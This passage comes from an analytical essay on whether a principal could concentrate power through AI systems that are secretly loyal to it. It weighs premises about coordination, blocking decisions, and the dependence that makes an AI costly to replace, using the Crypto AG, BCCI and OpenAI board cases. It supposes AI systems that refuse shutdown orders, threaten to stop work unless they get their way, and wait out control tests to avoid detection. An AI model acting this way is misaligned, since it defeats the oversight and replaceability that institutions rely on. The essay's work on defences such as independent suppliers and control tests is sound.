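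Some readers thought the politics implausible. One argued that it is hard to shift the balance of power massively without the losers noticing, and doubted that TikTok, despite its influence over what people watch, could ever have put a candidate friendly to the Chinese government in power. The reader guessed that subtle manipulation might make the chief's success ten times likelier, which would raise a chance of one in 1,000 to only about one in 100. The scenario's author replied that the AI was superhuman at politics and that the chief started out rich and admired. The reader accepted that a wildly superhuman AI would probably succeed, so they disagreed mostly about how capable the AI would be.

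The middle of the story is more believable. In 2026 OpenAI's staff let a test continue after tracing an alarm to it, and people may well worry less about a system they know is their own.

The story doesn't really deny premise 3, however, because the chief consolidates a great deal by getting his rivals' computers moved into one project, legally and in full view. Premise 4 fails instead, because only the loyalty of OpenBrain's systems is secret, and everybody already knows that they have one maker. Governments could make this path harder by buying military AI from several independent suppliers, as Forethought recommends. The chief would then have to corrupt systems he doesn't train, which would put him back in the position of someone trying to control separate firms.

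### What happens when somebody says no?

All of these arrangements look strong while nobody opposes them. Suppose the government orders the principal's 100 firms to hand over their computers. If they all obey, the principal has lost. If a few refuse, the government can deal with them one at a time. If they all refuse and support each other, they are acting jointly, and the principal faces the outcome described in premise 3.

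BCCI failed this test because it had no means of refusing when the Federal Reserve told it to give up its American banks. The owners of Crypto AG could not have made any customer keep the company's machines. Firms whose software has learned to charge high prices can't stop a regulator from making them change it.

A contest can also reveal power that was not visible on paper. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. But the employees had to act together and in public, which they could do because there is nothing shameful about supporting one's boss. AI systems that were secretly loyal to someone would expose that loyalty if they refused an order to shut down.

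Defenders of the reply can say that the principal may only need to block decisions, which takes much less influence than making them. Suppose that five agencies must all agree before the government can act, and that the principal has a 10% chance of gaining control of each one, independently of the others. Its chance of controlling all five is one in 100,000, but its chance of controlling at least one, which is enough to block action, is 41%. Forethought similarly notes that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

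Blocking is a good answer to premise 5, because a principal that can block the response doesn't have to defeat it. It is a weaker answer to premise 3, because it protects what the principal already has but doesn't add to it. Repeated blocking also leaves traces. A delay at one agency is normal, but if the same obscure law firm is involved in every delay, an investigator has a reason to look at its clients.

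Dependence may protect the principal better. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that the AI running their power grid is disloyal, and they would lose 1,000 if it were. Leaving it in place has an expected cost of 100, so they will keep it if replacing it would cost 150. They should replace it only if the probability of disloyalty exceeds the cost of replacement divided by the loss they fear, which is 15% here. If they come to rely on the AI twice as much and replacement costs 300, the threshold rises to 30%, assuming the feared loss stays the same. Below the threshold, nobody orders the AI's replacement, so it doesn't have to refuse an order or coordinate anything.

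BCCI had no such protection. The bank's tellers and branches had never depended on BCCI, so the Federal Reserve could remove the owner and keep the bank. An AI that does the work itself is much harder to separate from the business. But dependence protects it only while people have no substitute and doubt that the danger is real. If they became convinced that the AI meant to kill them, they would accept almost any disruption to replace it. And if the AI threatened to stop work unless it got its way, it would be calling a strike, one of the most visible forms of joint action.

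The remaining possibility is that no one ever contests the principal's control, so it gets its way without needing to know whether it would win a fight. Most of Crypto AG's customers never challenged its owners in 48 years because they didn't know there was anything to challenge. In the AI Futures scenario, people gradually get used to the chief's dominance until it seems normal.

Whether this works depends on what the principal wants. Crypto AG's owners wanted something their customers wouldn't miss. If a principal wants most of the world's electricity, or wants people out of the way, people will notice the loss. The principal can delay the contest for a long time but probably can't avoid it, unless people have lost the ability to object by then.

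Institutions could deliberately run small tests of their control, such as switching off an important AI system for a day or replacing it with a competitor's, to see who objects and what breaks. These tests would show how dependent the institutions had become and help keep the system easy to replace. They would reveal much less about the system's loyalty. In Axelrod's model, the owner of a hidden resource saves it for high stakes, so a patient principal would accept a day's interruption and wait for the system to be restored.
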